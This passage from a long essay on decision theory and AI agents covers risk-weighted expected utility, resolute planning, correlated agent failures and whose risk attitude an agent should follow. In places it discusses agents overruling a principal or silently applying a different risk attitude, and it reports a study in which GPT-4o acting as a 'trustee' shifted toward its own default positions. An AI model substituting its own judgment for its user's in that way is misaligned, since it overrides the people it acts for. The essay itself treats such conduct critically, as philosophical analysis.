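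The post originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are also safe from money pumps. It now includes a correction from Elliott Thornley, who pointed out that on the usual definition, an agent falls victim to a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free. By that definition, a sophisticated assistant that pays to have the gamble removed falls victim to a money pump.

An agent that recalculates its best plan at every step, considering only what can still happen, is a naive planner however well it calculates. To be resolute, it needs a record of the original problem and a way to respond to events the plan didn't cover, such as the bankruptcy of whoever was going to pay the $5 million. A sensible method is to add the new fact to the original problem and solve it again, still counting the risks that have already passed.

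Even if the assistant can keep to a plan, it may not be clear whether it should when its principal would now choose differently. Buchak contrasts two views of what an agent is, without choosing between them. On the first, a person is a series of selves who each make their own decisions and relate to one another much as separate people do. An assistant that insists on the sure million would then be siding with an earlier self against the one who has to live with the result. On the second, the agent is the whole person over time, and the plan is as much hers as her present wish.

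The principal's later preference is the stronger one in this case. Before the draw, she prefers the sure million by only 0.0099, but after it she prefers the gamble by 0.653. Multiplied by the 11% chance that the choice will arise, the later difference is still 0.072, about seven times the earlier one. Buchak says that a resolute plan may be a compromise between a person's earlier and later preferences, and a compromise here would probably be to gamble.

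The assistant has to ask its principal before the draw whether she wants to be held to the plan. If it waits until the choice arrives, she will ask for the gamble, and the result will be the same as drifting from the plan. If she agrees beforehand to be held to it, knowing that she will later want to gamble, the assistant has her authority to refuse. A risk function merely inferred from her past choices seems a weak basis for overruling a direct request.

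### Two bookmakers and a sure 40 cents

Bets offered one at a time can cause trouble even if the agent learns nothing between them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss if accepted or a missed gain if refused. In an example from James Joyce's commentary on Buchak's book, Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with a 30% probability occurs. A second bookmaker will pay him 50 cents to take the other side of the same bet.

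On its own, the first bet is worth only 9 cents to Jacob, so he refuses it. He would want at least 51 cents for the second, so he refuses that too. If he had accepted both, the payouts would have cancelled out and he would have kept 40 cents whatever happened.

Buchak answers that under REU, the price of a bet depends on which other bets the agent holds. Once Jacob holds the first bet, he should be willing to sell it for anything above 9 cents. Joyce objects that Jacob will never hold it, because he turns it down, and that refusing one bet is no reason to change the price of another. Buchak agrees about the price but says that Jacob should accept the first bet. If he knows that both offers are coming, he can compare whole plans. Taking either bet alone scores −1 cent, taking neither scores 0, and taking both scores 40 cents. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he will miss the gain,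 but he won't have knowingly passed it up.

This seems a good defence of Jacob's rationality, but it demands a lot of an assistant. An EU agent values the first bet at 30 cents and would take the other side for anything above 30 cents, so it accepts both offers without knowing that they are related. An REU agent has to track every open position and anticipate future offers. If Jacob used a separate assistant for each bookmaker and they didn't share information, he would lose the 40 cents.

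### Decisions that no longer come apart

Briggs makes a related complaint about complexity. Suppose a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an additive. Buying it has a utility of −50, −30 or −45 if it is cursed and 10, 30 or 15 if it isn't, depending on the topping and additive. An EU chooser can average the three cursed results into one number, do the same for the other three, and ignore the details. This shortcut generally fails under REU because grouping outcomes can change an REU score.

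Buchak replies that dividing a problem into parts fails less often than Briggs suggests. Every cursed result is worse than every other result, so a chooser can work out separately what each group contributes. The cursed group's contribution stays the same if the chooser learns more about the good yogurts, provided that the probability of a curse doesn't change and the groups don't overlap in rank. The chooser can't divide the problem by topping, because good and bad results occur both with and without one. Buchak suggests that this is right, since the curse should concern a buyer most.

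That is a reasonable answer for yogurt, but software often has to divide problems in less convenient ways. A travel assistant might use one program to compare flights and another to compare hotels. The best and worst trips will combine flights and hotels in many different ways, so neither program can summarise its part in a single number that the assistant can use under REU.

### When whole courses of action guide the agent

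Resolute choice avoids the money pumps, but Thoma argues that it also removes most of the practical difference between REU and expected utility. Her example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. An REU chooser with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would agree with him. One bet scores −$25, a hundred score $4,004.56, and any series of three or more scores above zero.

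If the bets come one a day for a hundred days, a sophisticated chooser knows that it would refuse the last one. That makes the bet before it effectively the last, so the chooser would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. It therefore refuses every bet, although at the start it would have paid up to $4,004.56 to commit itself to accepting them all. A resolute chooser commits itself without paying and accepts every bet.

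Thoma then asks why the plan should cover only these bets, since people make risky choices all their lives, about trains, lunches and savings. If a rational agent should try to choose as it would when considering all these choices together, a resolute REU agent will treat each small risk almost exactly as EU advises. If the agent considers only some of them together, the advice changes with how many it includes. For example, someone choosing between a reliable bicycle and an unreliable train, with the same odds and stakes as in Samuelson's bet, would cycle if she planned two journeys at a time but take the train if she planned three.

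A defender of REU could let agents choose how far ahead to look, or let them be resolute only sometimes. Thoma replies that almost any behaviour would then be consistent with the same risk function, so r would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk or give much guidance. As with the objection about uncertain prizes, her argument is strong for small, independent risks but not for a gamble so large that nothing else in the person's life can offset it.

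### What happens to planning algorithms

Most planning software works backwards from the end, a method called backward induction. It relies on an equation by the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, a is an action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and R is the immediate reward. The program finds the best action in each final situation, replaces that situation with a single number, and moves back a step. It never has to reconsider an action it has rejected, which makes large problems manageable.

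This procedure depends on independence. Before the program evaluates the draw, it compares the sure million with the gamble and discards one of them. That is safe only if the comparison would give the same result within the larger lottery. Under REU the result differs, and the program discards the sure million even though it is part of the best plan.

A designer can restore consistency by applying REU afresh at each step. The program scores the gamble at 1.653 and then treats that number as if it were a sure outcome. Before the draw, the risky plan offers an 89% chance of 1 and an 11% chance of 1.653, which gives

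1 + r(0.11) × (1.653 − 1) = 1 + 0.0121 × 0.653 = 1.008

The safe plan still scores 1, so the program plans to gamble and later does. In the staged version of lotteries C and D, the same method scores C at 0.0121 and D at 0.02, so the program gambles there too. Its choices are consistent, but they no longer show the Allais pattern. The score also depends on how the designer divides the problem, since lottery B scores 0.9901 in one step and 1.008 in two.

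Rules that work this way are called recursive or nested risk measures. They are common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to limit risk as well as earn reward, and they fit easily into Bellman's equation. Another common choice is an exponential utility function, which stays within EU and so causes no inconsistency but also cannot produce the Allais pattern.

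Other methods score the whole course of action. CVaR for the worst fraction q of results can be written as

CVaR = max over η of [η − E(max(0, η − X))/q]

where X is the total result and E is the expectation. For a fixed threshold η, this is an ordinary expected utility problem. Bellman's equation works again once the program includes the running total in its description of each situation. The designer solves the problem for many values of η and keeps the best. An agent that holds on to that η throughout is resolute, and one that picks a new η at every step can drift.

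Training can also target the REU score of complete runs. With r(p) = p², a training program can run the same policy in pairs, record the lower total reward from each pair, and adjust the policy to raise the average of those lower totals, which is the REU score. An agent trained this way on the staged lottery would learn to take the sure million. Agents that learn the full distribution of future rewards could apply many risk rules, but if they apply one only to the rewards still to come, they are naive planners again.

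The choice of method can matter more than the choice of risk function. With r(p) = p², Samuelson's hundred bets are worth −$2,500 if the agent applies the function afresh at each step, but $4,004.56 if it applies the function to the whole series. If a designer measured a principal's risk function with one-off questions and then used it at every step, the assistant would refuse a series of bets that the principal would gladly accept.

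## Thoma's rescue dispatcher and self-driving car: one user or many

Samuelson's colleague would have taken all hundred bets himself, but when a company supplies the same AI agent to many people, each of them may face a given choice only once, and only the company can decide how the agents will make it every time. Thoma asks whose choice it then is. An agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some person, who might be its user or someone who controls many such agents, such as a designer or regulator. She calls the question of which person it acts for the moral proxy problem, and argues that the answer determines whether the agent may be cautious.

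### Each choice made once

In the first of Thoma's two cases, an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, and the accidents are otherwise alike. A risk-neutral system sends the team to Accident 2, because the team would save 1.5 people there on average.

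In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches someone stumbling at the roadside, while a car carrying two people comes up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes.

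Thoma thinks that many people, even with time to reflect, would have the dispatcher save the one person for certain and the car stay in its lane to rule out killing two. She finds neither choice irrational or immoral. Both show pure risk aversion, since the value at stake is the number of lives. For anyone who doubts the dispatcher case, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble still saves slightly more people on average, 1.02 against 1, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with preferring the certain rescue.

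The car's caution is harder to defend than the dispatcher's. With r(p) = p², the dispatcher's gamble scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so REU recommends the certain rescue. With the same risk function, REU recommends that the car change lanes. If r(p) is a power of p, REU recommends staying only when the exponent is above about 480. Neither option guarantees that everyone survives, so REU favours staying only if the worst 0.1% of cases get more than half as much weight as the worst 0.3%. Weighted-linear utility can explain the caution more easily, because two deaths need only a little more than 1.5 times the weight of one.

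Thoma concludes that if the agent is a proxy for its user, it should be able to act with this kind of caution. Some philosophers already want to let owners adjust their cars' ethical settings. Her argument implies that those settings should include one for risk.

### The same choice made thousands of times

A designer decides how every dispatcher will act. Suppose there are 100 independent dispatches and the system must choose the same way each time. Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

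The lane choice needs more repetitions because deaths are rare. Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying kills 300 people on average and always changing kills 200. Changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people, and staying has about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250. Thoma thinks a designer who still chose the cautious rule would be unreasonably risk-averse.

This argument doesn't depend on the designer already accepting EU. With r(p) = p², a hundred gambles score about 141, against 100 for the certain rescues, and the gambles already score higher when the designer considers three dispatches together. Neither the user nor the designer is inconsistent, because the user faces only the single choice and the designer faces only the series. Samuelson's colleague faced both, so he had to explain why he would refuse one bet but accept a hundred.

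The number of repetitions the designer needs depends on how close the options are. The table gives the probability that the gamble saves fewer people in total than the certain rescue.

| Independent dispatches | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 33% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |
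| 27,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

Thoma uses the 34% version to make one person's caution look reasonable, but it also weakens the case against the designer's caution. A designer would need about 27,000 dispatches to be 99% confident that the gamble will save more people, and few designers will oversee that many dilemmas of this kind. A designer with r(p) = p² would accept the gamble at about 1,600 dispatches or more, even though at 1,600 it would still have a 29% chance of saving fewer people. Caution also gives up fewer lives in this version, an average of two over 100 dispatches instead of fifty.

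The two viewpoints also differ less when a single user faces the same choice often. Thoma notes that risk neutrality may then be right for the user as well. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to make this more common, because an agent that acts quickly can make the same kind of choice for its user many more times. The conflict is therefore greatest for choices that are rare and serious for each user but common across users as a whole.

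### Outcomes that move together

Thoma's totals depend on the outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that all hundred rescues at Accident 2 succeed if the same storm clears and fail if it doesn't. The gamble then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. This is the single choice with the number of people multiplied by a hundred, and a designer with r(p) = p² would choose the certain rescues.

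Even a weaker connection between the gambles removes the near-certainty. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes every gamble fail, and otherwise each gamble succeeds independently with a probability of 5/9. Each gamble still has a 50% chance of success overall, and the average is still 150 lives saved per hundred dispatches. But there is at least a 10% chance of saving nobody, however many dispatches there are. A designer might reasonably accept that risk, but would have to decide how much it mattered.

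There is a general formula for this. If each result has variance σ² and the average correlation between two results is ρ, the average of N results has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. For example, suppose 10,000 agents each manage a pension whose yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%. If the returns were independent, the standard deviation of the average return would be only 0.2%. With a correlation of 0.3 it would be about 11%, and if every agent held the same fund it would be the full 20%.

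In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models that trade. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Averaging across models could cut the variance of this part by at most about half, compared with a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether or not they came from the same company. The evidence is thin because the 21 pairs involve only seven models.

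The same researchers also ran a simulated market. With accurate information, the language models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. When every model read the same false commentary, which put the asset's value far too low, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as those of the random traders. Correlation makes the total depend on whether the shared information is right, so it is not always harmful.

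Using different models may not solve the problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a fleet in which every agent runs on its own model, but they all become more likely to follow one another at the same times, such as when they are under time pressure. It proves that adding more agents then never removes the randomness from the fleet's average result. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for a related problem, the possibility that one cause could produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates this risk from AI as low or manageable now, but expects it to grow as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

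Cars that run the same software can share errors too. If the software put the chance of the lane-change crash at 0.1% when it was really 0.2%, every car would make the same mistake, and always changing lanes would kill 400 people on average instead of 200. The designer can therefore no longer be almost certain that the risk-neutral rule will produce the better total. This doesn't show that the cars should stay in their lanes, because the estimate for the pedestrian might be wrong as well.

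### Who receives the total

Thoma also has trading agents in mind, but her argument is weaker for them even when outcomes are independent. Suppose 10,000 users each have a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. If their agents all gamble, the users will almost certainly receive about £1.5 million between them instead of £1 million. But about half of them will get nothing, and a cautious user has little reason to care that strangers did well. If the company pooled the winnings, it could pay everyone £145 with near certainty, and cautious users would have good reason to agree. Without pooling, the designer has to assume that one user's gain makes up for another's loss.

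That assumption is more natural for a public rescue service, whose purpose is to save as many people as it can. Another argument for the gamble doesn't depend on totals. Suppose each of the four people the team might save had been equally likely to be in any of the four positions. A cautious dispatcher that always chose the certain rescue would have given each of them a 25% chance of survival, while one that always gambled would have given them 37.5%. For each person the outcome is life or death, so the higher chance is better whatever their attitude to risk. This argument holds even for a single dispatch, and it doesn't require the outcomes of different rescues to be independent.

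However, people are not equally likely to be in every position. Someone who never drives faces different risks from someone who drives all day. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes could shift harm from people inside cars to more vulnerable people outside them, so fewer crashes are not necessarily fairer. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argues that lower total risk is not enough, and that self-driving cars should also avoid distributing risk unfairly and driving negligently.

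### The case for each viewpoint

Thoma's main argument for the user's viewpoint is liberal neutrality, the idea that powerful institutions shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. If a range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, letting each user choose is one way to respect that. In a seminar, Thoma pointed out that calling a fixed setting paternalistic begs the question, because overriding a choice is paternalistic only if it was the user's choice to make.

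Her other argument is that if the law holds users responsible for what their agents do, it seems unfair to give them agents whose choices make sense only across thousands of cases. German law, for example, makes users liable when a parking-distance system causes damage. Users are also closer to the harm, because they decide to use the agent, may see the accident happen and have to live with the memory.

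Commenting on a 2021 summary by Thoma, a reader objected that there may be no definite answer from the user's viewpoint. If it would be reasonable to go to either accident, a designer can't use judgements about the single case to decide which choice to program. This is a serious problem for an agent that has no identifiable user or can't ask its user. Where users can choose a setting, they should have that choice because there is no single answer.

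The strongest reason to take the designer's viewpoint is that designers make thousands of choices at once. To build cautious cars for cautious users, they would have to disregard deaths they could predict. Luck also matters, because two people may use identical cars in the same way when only one of the cars ever encounters a stumbling pedestrian. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of such cars should share responsibility. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the problem of luck, and would make the manufacturer's viewpoint a natural one for designing the cars.

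Coordination is another advantage of central control. If every owner chose a setting that favoured their own passengers, everyone might be worse off than under a common, more altruistic setting. Coordinated driving could also prevent traffic jams. But users can see these benefits for themselves and agree to a common rule, so the two viewpoints need not conflict. In Thoma's two cases, one agent's choices don't affect the others' results, so a cautious user gains nothing by agreeing to risk neutrality. The benefits of coordination therefore don't show that common rules should be risk-neutral.

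Adopting the designer's viewpoint also has the political drawback of giving governments and technology companies control over decisions that drivers and rescue workers used to make themselves. The agents would sometimes act against what those people would choose after careful thought. Clatterbuck and colleagues also raise the concern that large numbers of bold agents could drive up prices or pressure cautious people into risks they dislike, as fast traffic does to careful drivers.

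### When responsibility is shared

Thoma argues that it is hard to hold designers and users jointly responsible for what an AI system does when their viewpoints justify different acts. The common argument for shared responsibility is that both contribute to the system's behavior. But if cautious cars cause more deaths in total, it seems unfair to blame the designers, who were respecting users' attitudes. If risk-neutral dispatchers often save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, it seems unfair to blame the local authorities that used them. Negotiation doesn't solve the problem, because the parties must first agree whether they are negotiating about one dispatch or thousands.

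Clatterbuck and colleagues defend shared responsibility by asking who supervises the agent. They discuss two crashes from 2016. In the first, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck. If the driver had been told to supervise the car and was ready to take over, it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the second, a Google self-driving car hit a bus. If the passenger could not supervise the car and Google monitored and updated its software, Google was at least partly responsible. Google accepted some responsibility at the time.

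This helps to assign blame after a crash, but it doesn't settle which rule to program. It suggests that people can be responsible for different decisions that contribute to the same result. A manufacturer could be responsible for the rule it wrote and the probabilities behind it, and an owner for choosing to use the car, or for picking a cautious setting after learning what it does. Thoma accepts that owners usually decide whether to use an agent and may know how it will behave, but she replies that an owner can reasonably refuse responsibility for a feature that makes sense only as a policy for public safety. If so, a manufacturer that chooses the risk-neutral rule to improve the total outcome across many cases should expect to answer for the individual cases in which the rule fails.

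## The Rethink Priorities proposal: an AI agent as representative or as tool

In a 2024 report that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published with a grant from OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues treat the question of whom an agent acts for as a choice between two kinds of product, a representative and a tool. A representative stands in for its user, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk. A tool is meant to produce good results, so its developer should set its attitude to risk, or at least limit the attitudes a user can choose.

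Lawyers and personal assistants are representatives in this sense, while doctors and travel agents are not. Software that answers email and arranges meetings in someone's name represents them badly if it takes far bigger risks than they would. The proposal models a tool on the menu of funds in a workplace retirement plan and reproduces an example from the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, Schwab's conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, would have turned $10,000 into $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive portfolio, with 80% in stocks, would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers choose a portfolio, but experts decide what goes into each one, and no portfolio is all stocks or all bonds.

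Retirement saving also shows how copying a user could serve her badly. A cautious saver who picked every investment herself would probably choose government bonds or certificates of deposit each time, and would very likely end up with much less than with a mixed portfolio. An adviser who wants to defer to her must decide whether to follow her caution about each investment or her caution about her total savings at retirement.

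As with Samuelson's bets, the two can conflict even if her attitude never changes. Suppose she values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A stock fund returns 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, and a safe account pays 3%. Over one year, $10,000 in the fund is worth about $9,900 to her, while the same amount in the account is worth $10,300. Over thirty years, if returns are lognormal and independent from year to year, the fund is worth about $57,000 to her and the account only $24,300. An assistant that applied her attitude to each year separately would keep her money in the account until she retired.

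### Three positions on choosing for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma discusses a patient who values every year of her life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. With the second treatment she loses 1.8 years on average, so she chooses it if she is risk-neutral. If she is cautious, with the risk function r(p) = p², the second treatment is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so she chooses the first.

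Thoma sees three main positions on which attitude to risk someone should apply when he has to choose for a patient and knows her values and her attitude to risk. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any rationally permissible attitude, including his own. On the required view, he must apply one particular attitude, regardless of his own or the patient's. On the deferential view, he must apply the patient's.

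The two main arguments for deference are that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest, and that respecting her autonomy includes respecting how she wants to pursue her goals as well as what they are. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes a version by Nicholas Makins, who argues that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes.

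But hardly anyone thinks a self-driving car should defer to an owner who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit. Deference also causes problems when one chooser acts for several people. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people ten units of utility and the other nothing. With r(p) = p², each person values the toss at 2.5 units, so both prefer a guaranteed 3 units each. A chooser who defers to them produces six units in total, while the toss would produce ten however it landed. Someone who cares about equality might accept the smaller total, but Thoma cites proofs of several related conflicts.

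The philosopher Luc Bovens defends the permissive view. He thinks people can reasonably be more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, because they don't want to feel responsible for a terrible outcome. Thoma replies that if choosers may pick the attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may only be more cautious and never bolder.

When an AI agent makes the choice, the responsibility Bovens describes would presumably belong to its developer, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' own attitudes should count for something. They point out that doctors need not order every test an anxious patient wants, and that a financial adviser need not help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency. These examples are good reasons to let an agent refuse a task, but weaker reasons to let it accept the task and then apply an attitude different from the user's without telling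 the user.

### What people do when they choose for others

People don't consistently follow any of these rules. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took the same amount of risk for others as for themselves. But they were more cautious for others in medical decisions, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and took more risk for others in decisions about relationships, by almost 0.6. Financial decisions showed no overall difference, though people were more cautious for others when the options involved only losses. Nearly all the financial studies used small sums, so they are a poor guide to how people would invest someone else's pension.

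An average difference of zero doesn't show that people defer, because they could match the average attitude of the people they choose for and still misjudge most individuals. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020), a second and more informative meta-analysis, found that people's choices for others are largely unrelated to their predictions of what those others would choose. Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations. This gives the view only limited support, because people may well be failing.

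### A cautious default for unknown attitudes

An assistant with a new user can't defer to an attitude to risk it doesn't know. Buchak thinks we should defer to a person's attitude when we know it, and otherwise use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. Reasonable attitudes are a subset of rational ones that excludes extreme caution. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken would need the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without belts.

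Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes reasonably complain when someone acting for them is too cautious. A client whose financial planner is too cautious loses a chance of high returns, and future income is the same kind of good as the savings she already has. Treating a missed gain as less serious than a loss is itself a form of risk aversion. The carpool example is also persuasive partly because the passengers risk serious injury under one choice and a short delay under the other.

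The authors compare the problem to choosing between two tuberculosis tests, one that misses more infections and one that gives more false alarms. Which test is better depends on how much harm each error does. The same is true for Nate and Kate. If an assistant books the safe restaurant for Nate, he loses 0.25 by his own scoring. If it takes a chance on the better restaurant for Kate, and her r(p) is p², she loses 0.375 by hers. Assuming we can compare their utilities, booking is the better default if more than 40% of users are like Kate. Under Buchak's principle, the assistant should book even if only one user in a thousand is like her, provided her attitude is reasonable.

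The cautious default is least convincing when the safe option is terrible. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that we may sometimes take extra risks for another person, and that this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. A gamble might then be her only chance of a minimally decent life. The philosopher Jonker argues instead that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Jonker's view seems right when a vulnerable person still has something to protect, but Hecht's seems right if the safe option would leave her without a minimally decent life anyway.

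Buchak has since defended the default by arguing that choosing for someone is like distributing benefits among the different people she might turn out to be, and that justice gives priority to the worst off. Thoma objects that this reasoning would justify caution even when we know that the person prefers risk. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued for a single framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes.

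### A reckless bet that pays off

Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and could have lost them all. The bet paid off and left her with slightly more money than a safer investment would have. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether she has lost anything she values.

She has not if her caution is only a strategy for getting money, but she has if she also values keeping her savings out of danger. It is often hard to tell which kind of caution a person has. The authors imagine two travelers, Pat and Matt. Pat dislikes waiting at airports and missing flights as much as Matt does, but she arrives three hours early and he arrives one hour early. Pat may have a different strategy, or she may mind the wait less because it feels safe.

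Much of the case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk depends on whether those attitudes are part of what people value or only a strategy for getting it. Thoma argues that if people value the chances themselves, the usual reasons for deferring to their values also apply to their attitudes to risk. But if an attitude to risk is only a strategy, someone who acts for a person using a different reasonable strategy is still pursuing everything that person wants.

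This is awkward for Buchak, who treats attitudes to risk as strategies. On her theory, a cautious principal can be rational, but an agent seems free to pursue the same ends by taking more risk. In a 2021 paper, Nebel and Buchak even conclude that when reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, there is no fact about which is better for the person, whatever her own attitude. Buchak's requirement to defer to known attitudes therefore needs some justification besides the person's good.

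Respect for autonomy might give an agent a reason to follow its user's attitude to risk. Thoma tests this idea with a shopper who always picks the left-hand of two equally good lettuces. Picking the right-hand one for her would not be disrespectful. An attitude to risk seems more important than this habit, perhaps because it is part of someone's character or resembles a resolution she has made. Even so, a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act for her. An assistant can ask its user whether she is happy with that, and her answer should carry weight on either view of what attitudes to risk are.

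The adviser acted badly on both views. Even if caution is just a strategy, he was entitled to replace it only with another reasonable strategy, and risking all of a client's savings for a slightly better result is not reasonable. He also had no permission to make the bet.

### Paternalism and welfare

On one influential account, a person acts paternalistically if he interferes with someone's autonomy without her consent because he believes doing so will benefit her. An agent that replaces its user's caution with risk neutrality for her own good fits this description. Many welfare economists try to avoid paternalism by assessing people's welfare with whatever utility function fits their behaviour, without assuming that they maximise expected utility.

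Harrison and Ross, in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, point out that this doesn't make every choice a good one. They estimate a person's attitude to risk from a series of choices between lotteries, then count another choice as a mistake if it does badly when judged by that attitude.

For example, suppose someone who values every dollar equally has a 10% chance of losing $1,000, and her lottery choices fit r(p) = p². The risk is as bad to her as losing $190 for certain, so by her own standard a $150 insurance policy makes her $40 better off. By EU, it makes her $50 worse off, because the average loss is only $100. A $250 policy is a mistake by either standard. An assistant that assumed EU would cancel either policy for her own good, while one that used her own attitude to risk would cancel only the $250 policy.

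Harrison and Ross used the method in a consulting project for a South African seller of investment products. They acknowledge that it works only if people's attitudes to risk are stable enough to carry over from lotteries to investments. They conclude that economists must use ethical judgement in each case to decide whether an intervention is appropriate.

Another danger is that an agent built to judge its user's interests may just apply the underlying model's opinions. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this with language models and a hundred invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how each vote would affect that person's interests over time. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate, but 83%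 when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term.

The trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, such as carbon emissions. But the models' default positions already matched expert opinion on all of those questions, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned better about people's interests or just moved towards the models' defaults on every question.

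### Which preferences could justify a correction

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference. Stated preferences are those a user reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain her behaviour, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy her values and commitments. The best evidence of her deep preferences is probably what she prefers after careful thought, which we can call her considered preferences.

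Revealed preferences can't justify correcting someone who consistently chooses A and D in Allais's problem, because RDU and several other rules fit those choices. At most, revealed preferences could identify an occasional slip from her usual pattern. Stated preferences give an assistant slightly more evidence. If she says she accepts independence, her statement conflicts with her choices, but the conflict doesn't show which she should give up. People in the experiments described earlier often left such conflicts unresolved.

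Only her considered preferences could justify a correction. If an assistant shows her the lotteries ticket by ticket, and she rejects her pair of choices and says which one she wants to change, the assistant can act on that, but she will have made the correction herself.

The authors set deep preferences aside because they are the hardest to elicit. When a user's deep preferences differ from what the user says and does, the authors would have developers impose limits that don't come from the user. This approach is sensible for a reckless driver, who presumably wants to stay alive, but it is a poor basis for correcting the Allais pattern, because a developer has no similar reason to think that someone's deepest values include the independence axiom.

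### Why the authors build in no single theory

Clatterbuck and colleagues decline to build REU, CPT or any other formal theory into an agent as the true account of its user. Some experiments favour CPT, some favour rank-dependent rules without a reference point, and others cast doubt on rank dependence itself. For example, *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) found no evidence that the weight people give to an outcome depends on its rank. People seem to follow different rules, and one person may follow different rules at different times.

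The data for fitting a theory to one user are also poor. People are more cautious with large real payoffs than they expect to be when they answer hypothetical questions. Different methods of measuring risk aversion even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious.

The Rethink Priorities proposal is to first ask users how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitudes to risk. The developer would then match the user to one of five classes. For example, someone who answers 0 or 1 gets to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent would refine its behaviour separately in each area of life, because people's attitudes to risk in different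 areas have a correlation of only about 0.5.

This is a practical way to begin, but it still needs a rule for ranking actions from safe to risky. The authors suggest, among other options, looking at the worst 5% of possible results. Like CVaR, this would ignore the other 95%. A system that learned only from a user's ratings might also choose dominated options. A designer could use a formal theory to rule those out without assuming that the theory describes the user correctly.

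### The developer's duties of care

The authors favour the tool model, partly because individual attitudes are hard to measure and partly because developers owe users a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If people value their attitudes to risk for their own sake, an agent harms its user whenever it acts on an attitude she wouldn't endorse, so the developer has to calibrate it carefully. If the attitudes are only strategies, the agent harms her by causing losses or exposing her to unreasonable dangers, and limits on the agent matter more.

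Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. Under the Rethink Priorities proposal, developers should avoid negligence by testing agents with different attitudes to risk and publishing the results. For a travel agent, these could include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Publishing results is easier for a few standard agents than for millions of individually calibrated ones, which is probably the best practical argument for the tool model.

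Users who make an informed choice from a menu take on some of the responsibility, but the developer still has to decide which options to include. The authors doubt that it would be responsible to offer a financial assistant that might spend all of a client's money on lottery tickets. They give no general test for recklessness, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting.

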